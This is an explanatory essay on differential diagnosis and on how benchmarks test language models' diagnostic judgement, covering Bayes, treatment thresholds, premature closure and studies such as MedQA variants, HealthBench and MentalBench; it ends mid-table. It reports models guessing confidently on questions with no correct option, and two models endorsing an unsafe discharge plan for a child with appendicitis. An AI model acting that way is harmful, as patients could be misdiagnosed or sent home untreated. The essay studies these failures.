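# Differential diagnosis as a test of AI reasoning: when to commit to one diagnosis and when to keep several

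## When should a diagnostician name one disease, and when keep several?

A differential diagnosis is the list of diseases that remain plausible given what a doctor knows about a patient, and the term also covers the work of narrowing that list. Doctors need such lists because diseases far outnumber symptoms. The ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases listed around 13,000 conditions, and many of them can cause common complaints such as fatigue, chest pain or low mood. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, describes diagnosis as a loop. The doctor gathers information, interprets it, forms a working diagnosis, and repeats these steps if the information is not sufficient. A working diagnosis, in the narrow sense, is the disease the doctor acts on for now while others stay open, but the committee also uses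 the term for the whole list.

At some point in that loop, the doctor has to judge whether the evidence is enough to identify one disease or leaves several possible. This takes both medical knowledge and a sense of how much the evidence can support, which is why researchers have begun to test AI systems on the same judgement. This judgement is easiest to follow in a single patient's case.

A 28-year-old woman comes to a clinic after six weeks of low mood. She sleeps badly, has lost interest in her work and her friends, and cannot concentrate. This is a depressive episode, and at least two disorders produce it. People with major depressive disorder have only depressive episodes, while people with bipolar disorder also have, at some point in their lives, periods of abnormally raised mood and energy, called mania or, in a milder form, hypomania. At the visit, the two disorders can look exactly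 alike. Because they call for different long-term treatment, the doctor cannot just write down "depression".

The difference between them lies in her past. Psychiatrists use the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which lists the symptoms each diagnosis requires and the findings that rule it out. A past manic or hypomanic episode rules out major depressive disorder. A finding like this, which separates one disease from another with the same symptoms, is discriminating evidence. Few biological tests help in psychiatry, so the doctor has to ask her about past episodes, and she may not remember such a period as an illness.

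### What one answer does to the odds

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 20 of every 100 patients who come to this clinic with a depressive episode have bipolar disorder and the other 80 have major depressive disorder. The doctor asks all of them about past periods of elevated mood. Ten of the 20 with bipolar disorder (50 per cent) report one. Eight of the 80 without it (10 per cent) also do, because people describe a new love affair or a good summer after a bad winter in the same terms. The report is therefore five times as common among patients with bipolar disorder as among the rest, which gives it a likelihood ratio of five.

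Our patient reports such a period. She is now one of 18 people, of whom 10 have bipolar disorder, which makes about 56 per cent. Bayes' theorem gives the same result in terms of odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{20}{80} \times 5 = 1.25, \qquad p = \frac{1.25}{1 + 1.25} \approx 0.56$$

The answer has nearly tripled the probability of bipolar disorder, but it does not settle the diagnosis, because the probability of major depressive disorder is still 44 per cent. If the doctor had established a full manic episode, the diagnosis would be bipolar disorder by definition under the DSM criteria, but so far the doctor has only the patient's description of one. A "no" would not have settled the diagnosis either, since 10 of the 82 patients who answer no, or about 12 per cent, have bipolar disorder.

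The starting probability matters as much as the finding. In a population where only 1 patient in 100 has bipolar disorder, the same answer raises the probability to about 5 per cent. People are bad at accounting for the starting probability. The National Academies committee gives the example of pheochromocytoma, a rare tumour whose classic signs are headache, sweating and a racing heart. A doctor who sees all three in a patient with high blood pressure will tend to overestimate the chance of the tumour, because the signs fit so well and the doctor forgets how rare the disease is.

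A second finding with a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise our patient's probability of having the disease to 86 per cent, but only if the two findings are independent among patients with the same disease. If a patient reports elevated mood and hardly sleeping during the same weeks, multiplying both likelihood ratios partly counts the same evidence twice. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991) describes this problem in Pathfinder, a program that helped pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. An early version treated all microscopic features as independent given the disease, but in certain diseases, abundant follicles (round clusters of cells) make it much more likely that the channels between them are partly or wholly destroyed. A later version that modelled such dependencies diagnosed more accurately.

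Some findings come close to settling a diagnosis on their own, but almost every sign leaves other diseases possible. Textbooks treat Kayser–Fleischer rings, coloured rings at the edge of the cornea, as proof of Wilson's disease, a disorder of copper metabolism, but doctors have also described them in patients with other liver diseases.

### How sure is sure enough to treat?

Whether 56 per cent is enough depends on what the doctor would do with the answer. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked this out in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975, for the case where no further test is available. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out their definitions. The net benefit *B* is how much better off a patient who has the disease is with treatment than without it. The net harm *H* is how much worse off a patient who does not have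 the disease is with treatment than without it. If the probability of disease is *p*, treatment is worth giving when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

$$pB > (1-p)H \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

With a harm of 1 and a benefit of 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 20 per cent. Before our patient answered the question, her probability of bipolar disorder was exactly 20 per cent, so the doctor had no reason to prefer treating her for it to leaving it alone. It is now 56 per cent, well above the threshold. The threshold changes with the harm and benefit of treatment. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be close to certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

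Usually, though, there is something further the doctor could find out. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added a third option, testing, and derived the range of probabilities in which it beats both treating and waiting. Below a "testing" threshold the doctor should withhold treatment without testing. Above a "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without testing. Only in between should the doctor order the test and follow its result. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the two limits in terms of the test's sensitivity (*Se*, the share of people with the disease who test positive) and its specificity (*Sp*, the share of people without it who test negative). In the notation above, they are

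$$p_{\text{test}} = \frac{(1-Sp)\,H}{(1-Sp)\,H + Se\,B}, \qquad p_{\text{test-treat}} = \frac{Sp\,H}{Sp\,H + (1-Se)\,B}$$

At the lower limit, a positive result would raise the patient's probability of disease just to the treatment threshold, and at the upper limit, a negative result would lower it just to that threshold. Outside that range, no result could change what the doctor does.

Suppose the test for our patient is a long interview with her sister, who remembers the period well, and that such interviews have a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 per cent (again for illustration). With a harm of 1 and a benefit of 4, the interview is useful if the patient's probability is between about 3 and 69 per cent. Hers is 56 per cent, so the interview is worth doing. A negative result would lower her probability to 12 per cent, below the treatment threshold. If the sensitivity were only 80 per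 cent, the upper limit would fall to 53 per cent. A negative result would then leave her at about 22 per cent, still just above the threshold, so the doctor might as well start treatment without the interview. The useful range is narrower for a test that carries risks or costs. De Rooij and colleagues point out that this matters most for patients just above the lower limit, for whom it can be better to wait and see.

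For tuberculosis that does not show up under the microscope, calculated treatment thresholds are around 2 to 3 per cent, but most physicians say they would not treat below a probability of 20 to 50 per cent. In one of the studies that de Rooij and colleagues review, 28 health professionals in Rwanda gave an intuitive threshold of 52.5 per cent, against calculated values between 2.7 and 11.9 per cent. Clinicians seem to give more weight to a death they cause by needless treatment than to one they allow by not treating. Their thresholds also depend heavily on how ill the patient is. In a South African study using hypothetical HIV patients with possible tuberculosis, the treatment threshold was 79.6 per cent for a stable patient in hospital and 3.4 per cent for an unstable one.

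Another explanation for the gap is that a patient with a 5 per cent chance of tuberculosis very likely has something else, which may deserve treatment first. The simple formula covers only a choice between treating one disease and doing nothing. Our patient's doctor is choosing between two treatments, so the harm of wrongly treating her for bipolar disorder has to include the benefit she loses by going without the right treatment for depression. If that raises the harm from 1 to 6, the threshold rises to 60 per cent, and the same evidence no longer justifies treating her for bipolar disorder. De Rooij and colleagues say that the theory can and should take rival diagnoses into account, and that doing so is "not trivial".

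Djulbegovic and colleagues object instead to the classic formula's assumption that the probability of the disease and the value of the outcomes are independent. This assumption fails when the disease is the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot, and the formula then counts that event twice. They also include the patient's own values in the calculation, since two people can weigh the same side effect quite differently. Despite these objections, the probability a doctor needs before acting still comes from the consequences of acting and can be far below certainty.

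### Acting on one disease while the others stay open

A doctor can therefore treat for bipolar disorder when its probability is 56 per cent and still believe there is a 44 per cent chance that the diagnosis is wrong. Choosing a treatment doesn't require ruling out the other diagnoses. Kassirer, whom the National Academies committee quotes, wrote, "Absolute certainty in diagnosis is unattainable". On this view, the doctor's task is to reduce uncertainty enough to choose a treatment well.

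The committee describes the extreme case of a 90-year-old lawyer, still in practice, with a new 1.5-centimetre spot on the lung. Cancer was likely, and a biopsy carried a serious risk of killing the patient. The radiation oncologists were comfortable treating for lung cancer without confirming it. In more ordinary cases, doctors give antibiotics after a tick bite and antivirals after exposure to HIV before anyone knows whether the patient is infected.

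Treatment can also help test the diagnosis. If the patient gets better, that is some evidence for the working diagnosis, but the committee warns against relying on it, because patients often fail to respond even when the diagnosis is right and sometimes improve for other reasons when it is wrong. Depressive episodes, for example, often end on their own. So the doctor who has started our patient on treatment still needs to keep the alternative in mind and have some idea of what would make it the leading diagnosis again. The committee also wants doctors to tell the patient the working diagnosis and how uncertain it is.

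Heckerman was unusually strict in having Pathfinder list the possible diseases with their probabilities and leave the decision to people. In his book's worked example, a pathologist enters four observations and the program narrows more than 60 diseases to one, the early phase of AIDS. Heckerman calls the example atypical, because more than one disease usually remains. Naming one of them is then "a choice under uncertainty", which depends on how much the patient minds each possible mistake as well as on the evidence. Pathfinder contained a model of a typical patient's preferences and could have made that choice. Heckerman did not let it, because preferences vary and the program's diagnostic recommendations were somewhat sensitive to them. This seems right in principle, though doctors in a busy clinic will often want a single name.

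### Rivals, companions and diseases too dangerous to drop

Not every disease on a doctor's list is there for the same reason, and people easily run the reasons together.

Under the DSM criteria, a patient cannot have both major depressive disorder and bipolar disorder. Whatever raises the probability of one therefore lowers that of the other, and if no other disease is possible, the two probabilities add up to 100 per cent. Pathfinder treated all its diseases as mutually exclusive. Heckerman could justify that because two diseases in the same patient nearly always appear in different lymph nodes, or in different parts of one node.

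Other illnesses can be present together. Our patient may have both bipolar disorder and an anxiety disorder, and evidence for the second need not make the first less likely, so their probabilities can add up to more than 100 per cent. In medicine, Ockham's razor is the advice to look for one disease that explains everything, while Hickam's dictum is that a patient can have as many diseases as he pleases. Aberegg, Poole and Locke describe their paper *Hickam's Dictum* (2024) as the first formal analysis of the matter. According to the medical news site MDedge, they reviewed 220 published case records and problem-solving reports, and the final diagnosis was a unifying one in every case. Journals choose such cases partly because they have a neat solution, so this probably overstates how often a single diagnosis explains everything in ordinary patients. The researchers also surveyed 265 physicians,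 of whom 79 per cent picked the coincidence of two unrelated diseases, both causing symptoms, as the least likely kind of multiple diagnosis. According to a notice of the study on Newswise, when patients do have several diagnoses, usually one disease has caused another, one was there already, or one causes no symptoms and was found by chance.

Patients do sometimes have several diseases at once, though this is rare. *Not Everything Has a Single Diagnosis* describes a patient who had a collapsed lung, an inflamed pancreas and bleeding in the upper gut. The patient was vomiting blood and had chest pain and trouble breathing, which together suggested Boerhaave syndrome, a rupture of the gullet. If a doctor lists three diseases in such a case, a reader can't tell from the list alone whether the doctor thinks the patient has one of them or all three.

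Some diseases stay on the list because missing them would be disastrous. The National Academies committee names aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, and pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. Prompt treatment can help so much more than unnecessary treatment harms that the threshold for testing or treating becomes very low. In the formula above, a benefit 99 times the harm gives a threshold of 1 per cent, so a doctor may keep aortic dissection on the list at 2 per cent while thinking the patient probably doesn't have it. The same applies in psychiatry, where low oxygen, head injuries and brain infections can all look like mental illness. The committee notes that doctors are prone to overlook physical disease in patients who already have a psychiatric diagnosis.

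### A poor account and a hard case

A doctor may be unable to choose between competing diagnoses for two very different reasons. *MentalBench* (2026), a collection of synthetic psychiatric cases for testing language models, varies them separately.

One is information incompleteness, where facts are missing from the account of the patient or are unclear in it. Suppose our patient says only that she "was flying for a bit last spring". She does not say how long it lasted, whether she slept, or whether anyone else noticed. Those facts exist, but the doctor does not have them. Kappen, Noordegraaf and colleagues (2020) distinguish uncertain information from ambiguous information in *Decision Support in the Context of a Complex Decision Situation*. Information is uncertain when its exact value is unknown but the probabilities are known, as with a test whose error rate is on record. It is ambiguous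 when it has several possible readings and nobody can put probabilities on them. The remark about "flying" is ambiguous. The likelihood ratio of 5 was for a clear report of elevated mood, and we cannot tell what ratio to give this remark.

Diagnostic complexity is difficulty that comes from diseases sharing symptoms, even when the account is clear. For example, a man's chart may precisely describe a long depressive episode and voices that accuse him of crimes. These symptoms fit both severe depression with psychotic symptoms and schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychosis with episodes of disturbed mood. To tell them apart, the doctor must establish whether the psychotic symptoms persist for at least two weeks independently of the mood episode. If the chart includes that fact, a doctor who knows the rule can narrow the list to one disease, but a doctor who doesn't know it may overlook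 the fact. If the chart omits it, both diagnoses remain possible, however clear the rest of the chart is.

The categories overlap, since a missing fact that would distinguish between diagnoses is still a missing fact, but the remedies differ. The doctor needs to ask better questions in general when the account is vague, and to know which single question is worth asking when the case is complex.

### What each mistake costs

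Premature closure means settling on a conclusion before the evidence supports it. *Delayed diagnosis of pulmonary angiosarcoma in a patient presenting with recurrent hemoptysis* gives an example. The patient was coughing blood, feverish and breathless, and the doctors gave antibiotics for presumed pneumonia. They attributed the shadows on the lung images to heart failure, and did not change their minds when the images grew worse after treatment to drain the fluid. A rare cancer of the blood vessels in the lung explained all of these findings. Treating for pneumonia first was defensible because it is much more common, but the doctors failed to reconsider other diagnoses as later findings came in.

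Psychologists trace the habit of settling on one diagnosis to fast pattern recognition, which works well most of the time. The National Academies committee explains that when a patient's symptoms match one remembered disease closely enough, a doctor may reach a diagnosis without deliberately comparing alternatives. Overconfidence strengthens the habit, particularly among clinicians who get no feedback on their diagnoses, and a doctor who never hears how a case ended tends to count it as a success. Training also encourages the habit. *Navigating Medicine's Uncertainties* describes a medical culture that stresses labelling a presentation and committing to a diagnosis, sometimes at the expense of admitting doubt.

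Nobody has a precise count of the harm from diagnostic errors, but the National Academies committee concluded that most people will probably experience at least one inaccurate or late diagnosis in their lifetime. In lymph-node pathology, studies from the early 1980s cited by Heckerman found that non-specialists disagreed with experts as much as half the time. Mistaking Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, for mononucleosis leaves the patient without urgent treatment and much more likely to die, while the reverse error puts the patient through expensive, painful and debilitating treatment for a cancer they don't have.

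The second patient also shows what can happen when doctors pursue every possibility. Suppose a doctor tests 1,000 patients for a disease that 10 of them have, with a test that is 90 per cent sensitive and 90 per cent specific. Nine of the 10 test positive, but so do 99 healthy people, who then face further tests or treatment they don't need. The National Academies committee warns of such cascades, and adds that overly aggressive testing puts patients at greater risk without making diagnoses more certain. It attributes the overuse of tests partly to doctors' fear of missing something important and their discomfort with uncertainty, and quotes the surgeon Atul Gawande, who wrote that "I am far more concerned about doing too little than doing too much". A scan he should have ordered could stay with him for years, but he couldn't remember anyone he had sent for an unnecessary one a decade earlier.

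## Why do ordinary medical exam questions not test this judgement?

Researchers who test language models on medicine have mostly used questions from doctors' licensing exams. One widely used collection is MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020). The English part of MedQA has 12,723 questions from US medical board exams and mock papers.

In one of their sample questions, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urinating for three days. He and his girlfriend always use condoms, but when asked about recent travel he admits to unprotected sex on a trip to Cancun. His urine contains white blood cells and no blood, and a culture grows nothing. The question also gives his temperature, pulse and blood pressure, his diabetes and his mother's arthritis. The candidate has to pick the most likely cause from four options: chlamydia (the correct answer),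 lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis.

Answering this question takes medical knowledge, but somebody has already done much of the diagnostic work. The most useful fact in the case is the unprotected sex, which came out only because a doctor thought to ask about travel. The test-taker can read it in the question. In The Gateway's article *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, says that "Multiple choice exams provide all the necessary information to answer the question", which is not the situation doctors face.

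The answer options also partly narrow the possible diagnoses. Gonorrhoea is another common cause of the same complaint after unprotected sex, and a doctor would normally test for both, but it isn't among the options. Jin and colleagues randomly deleted one wrong option from each US question, leaving four. That is harmless in an exam because the right answer stays the same, but leaving a serious rival out of a differential diagnosis makes the remaining disease look more certain than the evidence justifies. *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0’s Capabilities in the United Kingdom Medical Licensing Examination (UKMLA)* found that the older model GPT-4 did worse on UK exam questions without options, and the researchers wrote that the options "removed uncertainty". Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a similar gap in a study of 21 models, which diagnosed well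 from comprehensive information but did worse at differential diagnosis when information was lacking.

An exam candidate cannot answer "chlamydia or gonorrhoea" or ask for another test first. Jin and colleagues define the task as choosing the single most appropriate option, so a model's answer must leave out the second diagnosis even when both are plausible.

An exam score also does not show how the model ruled out the other diseases, which is most of a differential diagnosis. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, tested this on questions from the MIR, the exam that Spanish doctors sit for specialty training. They asked four open models of 8 to 27 billion parameters to explain why they accepted or rejected each option, and had a fifth model compare the explanations with physicians' commentaries. In 13 to 38 per cent of correct answers,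 the model had rejected at least one wrong option for a clinically unsound reason. For example, MedGemma-27B, a model tuned for medicine, correctly chose lung cancer for an ex-smoker with newly clubbed fingertips, but it ruled out pulmonary fibrosis on the ground that fibrosis does not usually cause clubbing, when in fact it often does. The grading model made some mistakes, and no physician checked it, so the percentages are probably somewhat too high.

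### Why the scoring rewards a guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores none, so answering is the better strategy however small *p* is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that such benchmarks reinforce confident guessing, and that adding a few tests of honesty will not help much while the main leaderboards still penalise abstaining.

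The obvious remedy is to take points away for errors. If a wrong answer costs *c* points and a blank costs nothing, answering pays when

$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

This is Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold again, with a benefit of 1 and a harm of *c*. An examiner can therefore choose a threshold *t* and set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 50 per cent gives a penalty of 1 point, and 90 per cent gives a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for 75 per cent, but their own formula gives 3. They want benchmarks to state the threshold in the question, so that the model can take the penalty into account. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale. With a threshold of 85 per cent, a right answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85. The paper notes that the rule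 gives a model a reason to abstain but does not ensure that the model can estimate its chance of being right accurately.

The MIR has had such a penalty for years. A right answer gains three marks and a wrong one loses one, so *c* is 1/3 and answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 25 per cent. A blind guess among four options has exactly that chance. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues scored their four models on 1,552 questions from eight years of the exam. For each answer, they estimated the chance of being right from how often the model had been right at a similar level of confidence in the other years. They would have left a question blank if the estimate fell below 25 per cent, but none did. Even in the least confident tenth of their answers, the models were right 29 to 47 per cent of the time.

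The models' confidence gave some indication of which answers were doubtful. For each of the three larger models, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 80 per cent of the time. But the exam gave the models no way to use this to raise their scores. Gemma-3-27B got 38.7 per cent right in the tenth of questions where it was least confident, so leaving those blank would have raised its score only if a wrong answer lost more than about 0.63 of the marks a right one earned. The MIR deducts 0.33. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues conclude that this penalty is too mild to distinguish a model whose confidence reflects its accuracy from one whose confidence doesn't, and point out that a wrong recommendation in a hospital can do far more harm than a deferral.

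Raising the penalty still does not produce a test of differential diagnosis. The woman from the clinic has a 56 per cent chance of bipolar disorder and a 44 per cent chance of major depressive disorder. Her doctor should answer "bipolar disorder" if the penalty is 1, but "I don't know" if it is 2, because the threshold rises to 67 per cent. Whatever the penalty, a doctor who can only choose one diagnosis or leave a blank cannot report that the patient has one of two disorders. The test has to accept more than one diagnosis, or require probabilities and mark them with a proper scoring rule, under which honest probabilities get the best expected score.

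### Taking the right answer away

One way to test restraint with multiple-choice exam questions is to remove the correct option, so that the right response is to abstain. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models this way between November 2025 and April 2026. They used 500 questions from MedQA and 490 from AfriMed-QA, a collection from more than 60 medical schools across Africa. They removed the correct option from half of each set and mixed these questions with the unaltered ones, without telling the models which were which.

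Although the original prompt allowed the models to abstain, they chose one of the wrong options in 55 to 81 per cent of the altered MedQA questions and 53 to 82 per cent of the altered AfriMed-QA questions. Handler and colleagues then added a safety prompt in which they told the models that they must abstain unless highly confident that one option was clearly correct, and that withholding judgement is always safer than guessing. The average rate of wrong choices fell from about 70 to about 48 per cent on both sets.

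Handler and colleagues also tested the models on open-ended questions, with a safety prompt that asked them to recommend urgent care where needed and to be candid about missing information. The table gives the percentage of cases counted as premature closure, first with the baseline prompt and then with the safety prompt.

| Questions | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 |
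|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, right option removed | 81 → 65 | 78 → 53 | 55 → 48 | 64 → 42 | 75 → 29 |
| AfriMed-QA, right option removed | 82 → 66 | 74 → 48 | 53 → 45 | 68 → 47 | 73 → 34 |
| HealthBench | 25 → 19 | 45 → 38 | 34 → 28 | 21 → 16 | 24 → 16 |
| Adversarial queries | 59 → 51 | 91 → 82 | 77 → 62 | 74 → 54 | 90 → 76 |

The safety prompt lowered four of the models' accuracy on the unaltered exam questions by an average of only 1.0 percentage point. Grok 3 improved most on the altered questions, but it also became noticeably less accurate on the questions that did have a right answer, so part of its gain came from abstaining more often in general.

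It is less clear what the altered questions measure. Deleting chlamydia from the question about the man back from Cancun leaves lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. Tuberculosis of the urinary tract is a textbook cause of white cells in the urine with a negative culture. It is a very unlikely explanation for three days of pain after unprotected sex, but it is arguably the best of the three, and the question asks for the most likely cause. Handler and colleagues told the models to select the best answer or to abstain if no option was appropriate. A model may pick tuberculosis because it rates it as likely, or only because it is following the usual exam rule of choosing the least bad option. Adding an instruction not to guess had a large effect, which suggests that the exam rule explains a good part of the problem. Even then, every model except Grok 3 still picked a wrong option in more than 40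 per cent of cases.

More importantly for differential diagnosis, recognizing that no option fits is a different skill from recognizing that several do. The altered questions have no acceptable option, while our patient with the depressive episode has two acceptable diagnoses. A model could check each option against the facts, reject any that fall below some threshold, and name the best of the rest. It would do well on the altered questions but would still drop major depressive disorder from her list every time. Whether a model abstains correctly is therefore only weak evidence of whether it can keep two diagnoses open.

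### When the right move is to ask

HealthBench, the source of most of the open-ended questions, is a set of 5,000 health conversations, each with physician-written criteria for a good response. Handler and colleagues used 861 of them. In 181 of these, the user had left out needed context and nothing suggested danger. In another 180, context was missing but the situation might be urgent. With the baseline prompt, the rate of premature closure was 73 to 96 per cent on the low-risk questions and 5 to 36 per cent on the possibly urgent ones. Handler and colleagues infer that models react to signs of danger but overlook missing information when a case seems harmless.

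That may be true, but the gap between the two figures is partly a result of different marking rules. On a low-risk question, a model failed if it answered without seeking clarification. On an urgent one, it failed if it gave advice without appropriate escalation, such as sending the patient to emergency care. A model that never asks anything but sends every alarming case to hospital would fail nearly all the low-risk questions and pass the urgent ones.

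One of Handler and colleagues' examples raises a further doubt about the label "premature closure". A patient described recurrent hand tremors without clear cause or context. With the baseline prompt, Grok 3 gave a detailed differential diagnosis and some interim advice, then recommended follow-up care, which Handler and colleagues present as premature closure. With the safety prompt, it mentioned possible causes only briefly, put seeing a healthcare provider first and explained when to seek emergency care. Grok 3's score on the physicians' criteria rose from 0.08 to 0.75.

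The first response was not premature closure in the usual sense, because Grok 3 had not settled on a diagnosis but had listed the possibilities a doctor with a vague account should have in mind. It arguably fits the broader definition used by Handler and colleagues, which is committing to a response when the information is insufficient. Interim advice is a kind of commitment, since what suits one cause of tremor may not suit another. A worried patient also can't do much with a long list, when a question about medicines or alcohol might have shortened it. But the fault there is failing to ask, and a model can fail to ask while keeping every plausible diagnosis open. The figure of 73 to 96 per cent is therefore best read as the share of cases in which models answered a vague question without seeking clarification.

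*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) separates the two faults more carefully. A model may be overconfident in a wrong diagnosis, in which case better calibration would help. Or it may have low confidence and answer anyway because its policy favours responding, in which case training in when to ask or abstain would help. To tell these faults apart, the paper suggests using pairs of cases, one answerable and one with too little information, and recording the model's confidence and what it does. Handler and colleagues came close to this with their exam questions, but they used different questions for the altered and unaltered halves, so their results cannot show whether a model changes its response when only the evidence changes.

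The remaining 191 questions came from HealthBench Professional, where physicians had written them to provoke unsafe answers. One described a five-year-old with fever and every classic sign of appendicitis, with instructions to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan under both prompts, in some responses while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. In those responses, the models had the right diagnosis, and their serious failure was to follow an unsafe instruction.

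The open-ended results have other limits. The baseline prompt asked for a "clear, direct" response, which does little to encourage a model to ask questions first. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 marked the responses, and both were also among the models tested. The main results use the marks from GPT-5.4, which itself scored highest on HealthBench. The two markers agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.685, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but two models can share a bias. The safety prompt was also deliberately simple, so a better one might do more. The exam results are more reliable because they don't depend on a marker.

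### Scoring the shift in belief

Medical teachers recognised the limits of exam questions long before language models existed, and some turned to the script concordance test. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes how to build one. Each case is a short scenario that even experts could not resolve with the facts given. The examinee reads a hypothesis ("if you were thinking of"), then a new finding ("and then you were to find"), and rates the finding's effect on the hypothesis from −2 to +2, where 0 means no effect. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a 63-year-old woman arrives at the emergency department with weakness on her left side. The hypothesis is a stroke, and the new finding is that she uses a vaginal oestrogen cream once a day.

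There is no single right answer. Ideally 15 or more experienced doctors take the test first, and an examinee's credit for an answer depends on how many of them chose it:

$$\text{credit} = \frac{\text{panel members who chose this answer}}{\text{panel members who chose the most popular answer}}$$

If fifteen members chose −2, two chose −1 and one chose 0, those answers earn 1, 0.13 and about 0.07, and the positive answers earn nothing. In an ordinary exam, examiners throw out a question that divides the experts. In this test, moderate disagreement is welcome because it makes a question better at separating experienced examinees from inexperienced ones, though very wide disagreement is noise.

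McCoy and colleagues gave 750 such questions to language models in a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. An early version, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, tested four models, and GPT-4o scored highest with 63.6 per cent. The final study tested ten. According to PcMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 67.8 per cent, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9, while DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1. The study compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The better models matched or beat the students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

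The models chose ratings at the ends of the scale too often. They were particularly bad at recognising irrelevant findings. The Gateway reports that about 30 per cent of the questions contained one, and that the models treated it as significant about 90 per cent of the time. The University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) adds that some recent changes meant to improve models' reasoning had made this overconfidence worse. But those changes can't have been purely harmful, because o3, a reasoning model, scored highest. All of these models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

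An examinee can score about half marks on these tests by answering 0 to every question. Lubarsky and colleagues calculated that this would score 52 to 53 per cent on each of three real tests, slightly above the medical students' average on one of them. Those tests had about as many questions with 0 as the panel's most common answer as McCoy's had irrelevant findings, so Gemini's 52.1 per cent may be no better than a model would score by always answering 0. Doctors also tend to avoid the ends of the scale. Panel members on the three tests chose −2 or +2 in only 18 to 32 per cent of their answers. A model that gets the direction right but answers +2 where most of the panel chose +1 loses much of the credit, so some of what looks like overconfidence may be a different reading of the scale. The irrelevant findings are better evidence of overconfidence, because the models rated them as having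 an effect when the experts rated them as having none.

Each question in a script concordance test also deals with only one hypothesis, and the standard instructions tell examinees to ignore other diagnoses. *Effects of two different instructional formats on scores and reliability* (van den Broek, van Asperen and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a 15-month-old boy who has been crying for two days. The hypothesis is constipation, and the new finding is that he keeps tugging at his right ear. A doctor would now suspect an ear infection and think constipation less likely, but under the standard instructions the expected answer is that nothing has changed. Van den Broek and colleagues told 29 final-year students to take the differential diagnosis into account, and these students chose "no influence" for 23 per cent of the questions, against 40 per cent among 30 students given the standard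 instructions. Average scores hardly differed, but the test became less reliable, so the researchers advised against the change. An examinee can therefore do well on the standard version without weighing diseases against each other or deciding which diagnoses belong on the list.

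## How can a benchmark make cases whose right answer is known to be one diagnosis or several?

An examiner marks a model's list of diagnoses against a reference list of the diagnosis or diagnoses that count as right for that case. The reference list for an exam question has one entry, and the question's author can keep adding facts until one option clearly beats the others. Testing whether a model keeps two diagnoses open requires cases where someone knows that the evidence leaves exactly two possible, and which two they are.

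One way is to write each case from explicit diagnostic rules. Psychiatry suits this approach because a standard manual, the DSM-5, already states its diagnoses as rules. *MentalBench*, released in February 2026, turned those rules into data for 23 disorders and used language models to write 24,750 patient cases from them. Because the evidence for each case was selected in advance, the rules determine which diagnoses the case should leave open.

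### Turning the manual into rules a program can use

The researchers stored the rules in a knowledge graph, a network of linked entries. The smallest entries are 84 symptoms, each with several concrete forms, so loss of interest can appear as giving up a hobby in one case and avoiding friends in another. Many symptoms belong to groups, such as a depressive episode, which requires at least five symptoms over at least two weeks, including a core symptom. Each disorder has links to the symptoms and groups it requires and any further conditions, such as whether the patient must have lived through a traumatic event.

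The 87 entries that connect a suspected disorder to a rival are the important ones for differential diagnosis. Each has a triggering condition (the finding that makes a doctor consider the rival), a key difference between the two disorders, and discriminating rules for choosing between them. For example, some manic symptoms in a patient with depression trigger the comparison between major depressive disorder and bipolar I disorder, the form of bipolar disorder with full mania. The key difference is whether the patient has ever met the criteria for a manic episode. If so, the diagnosis is bipolar I disorder. If the symptoms fall short and the patient has no history of mania, it is major depressive disorder.

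A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist reviewed and corrected the graph over several rounds. For instance, an earlier version treated hopelessness as a form of low mood, and they made it a separate symptom because the criteria for persistent depressive disorder depend on it.

### From a seed to a patient

Every case starts as a seed, a short structured record of the symptoms, their duration and the right answer. There are four types.

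| Type of case | What the text contains | Right answers | Seeds | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
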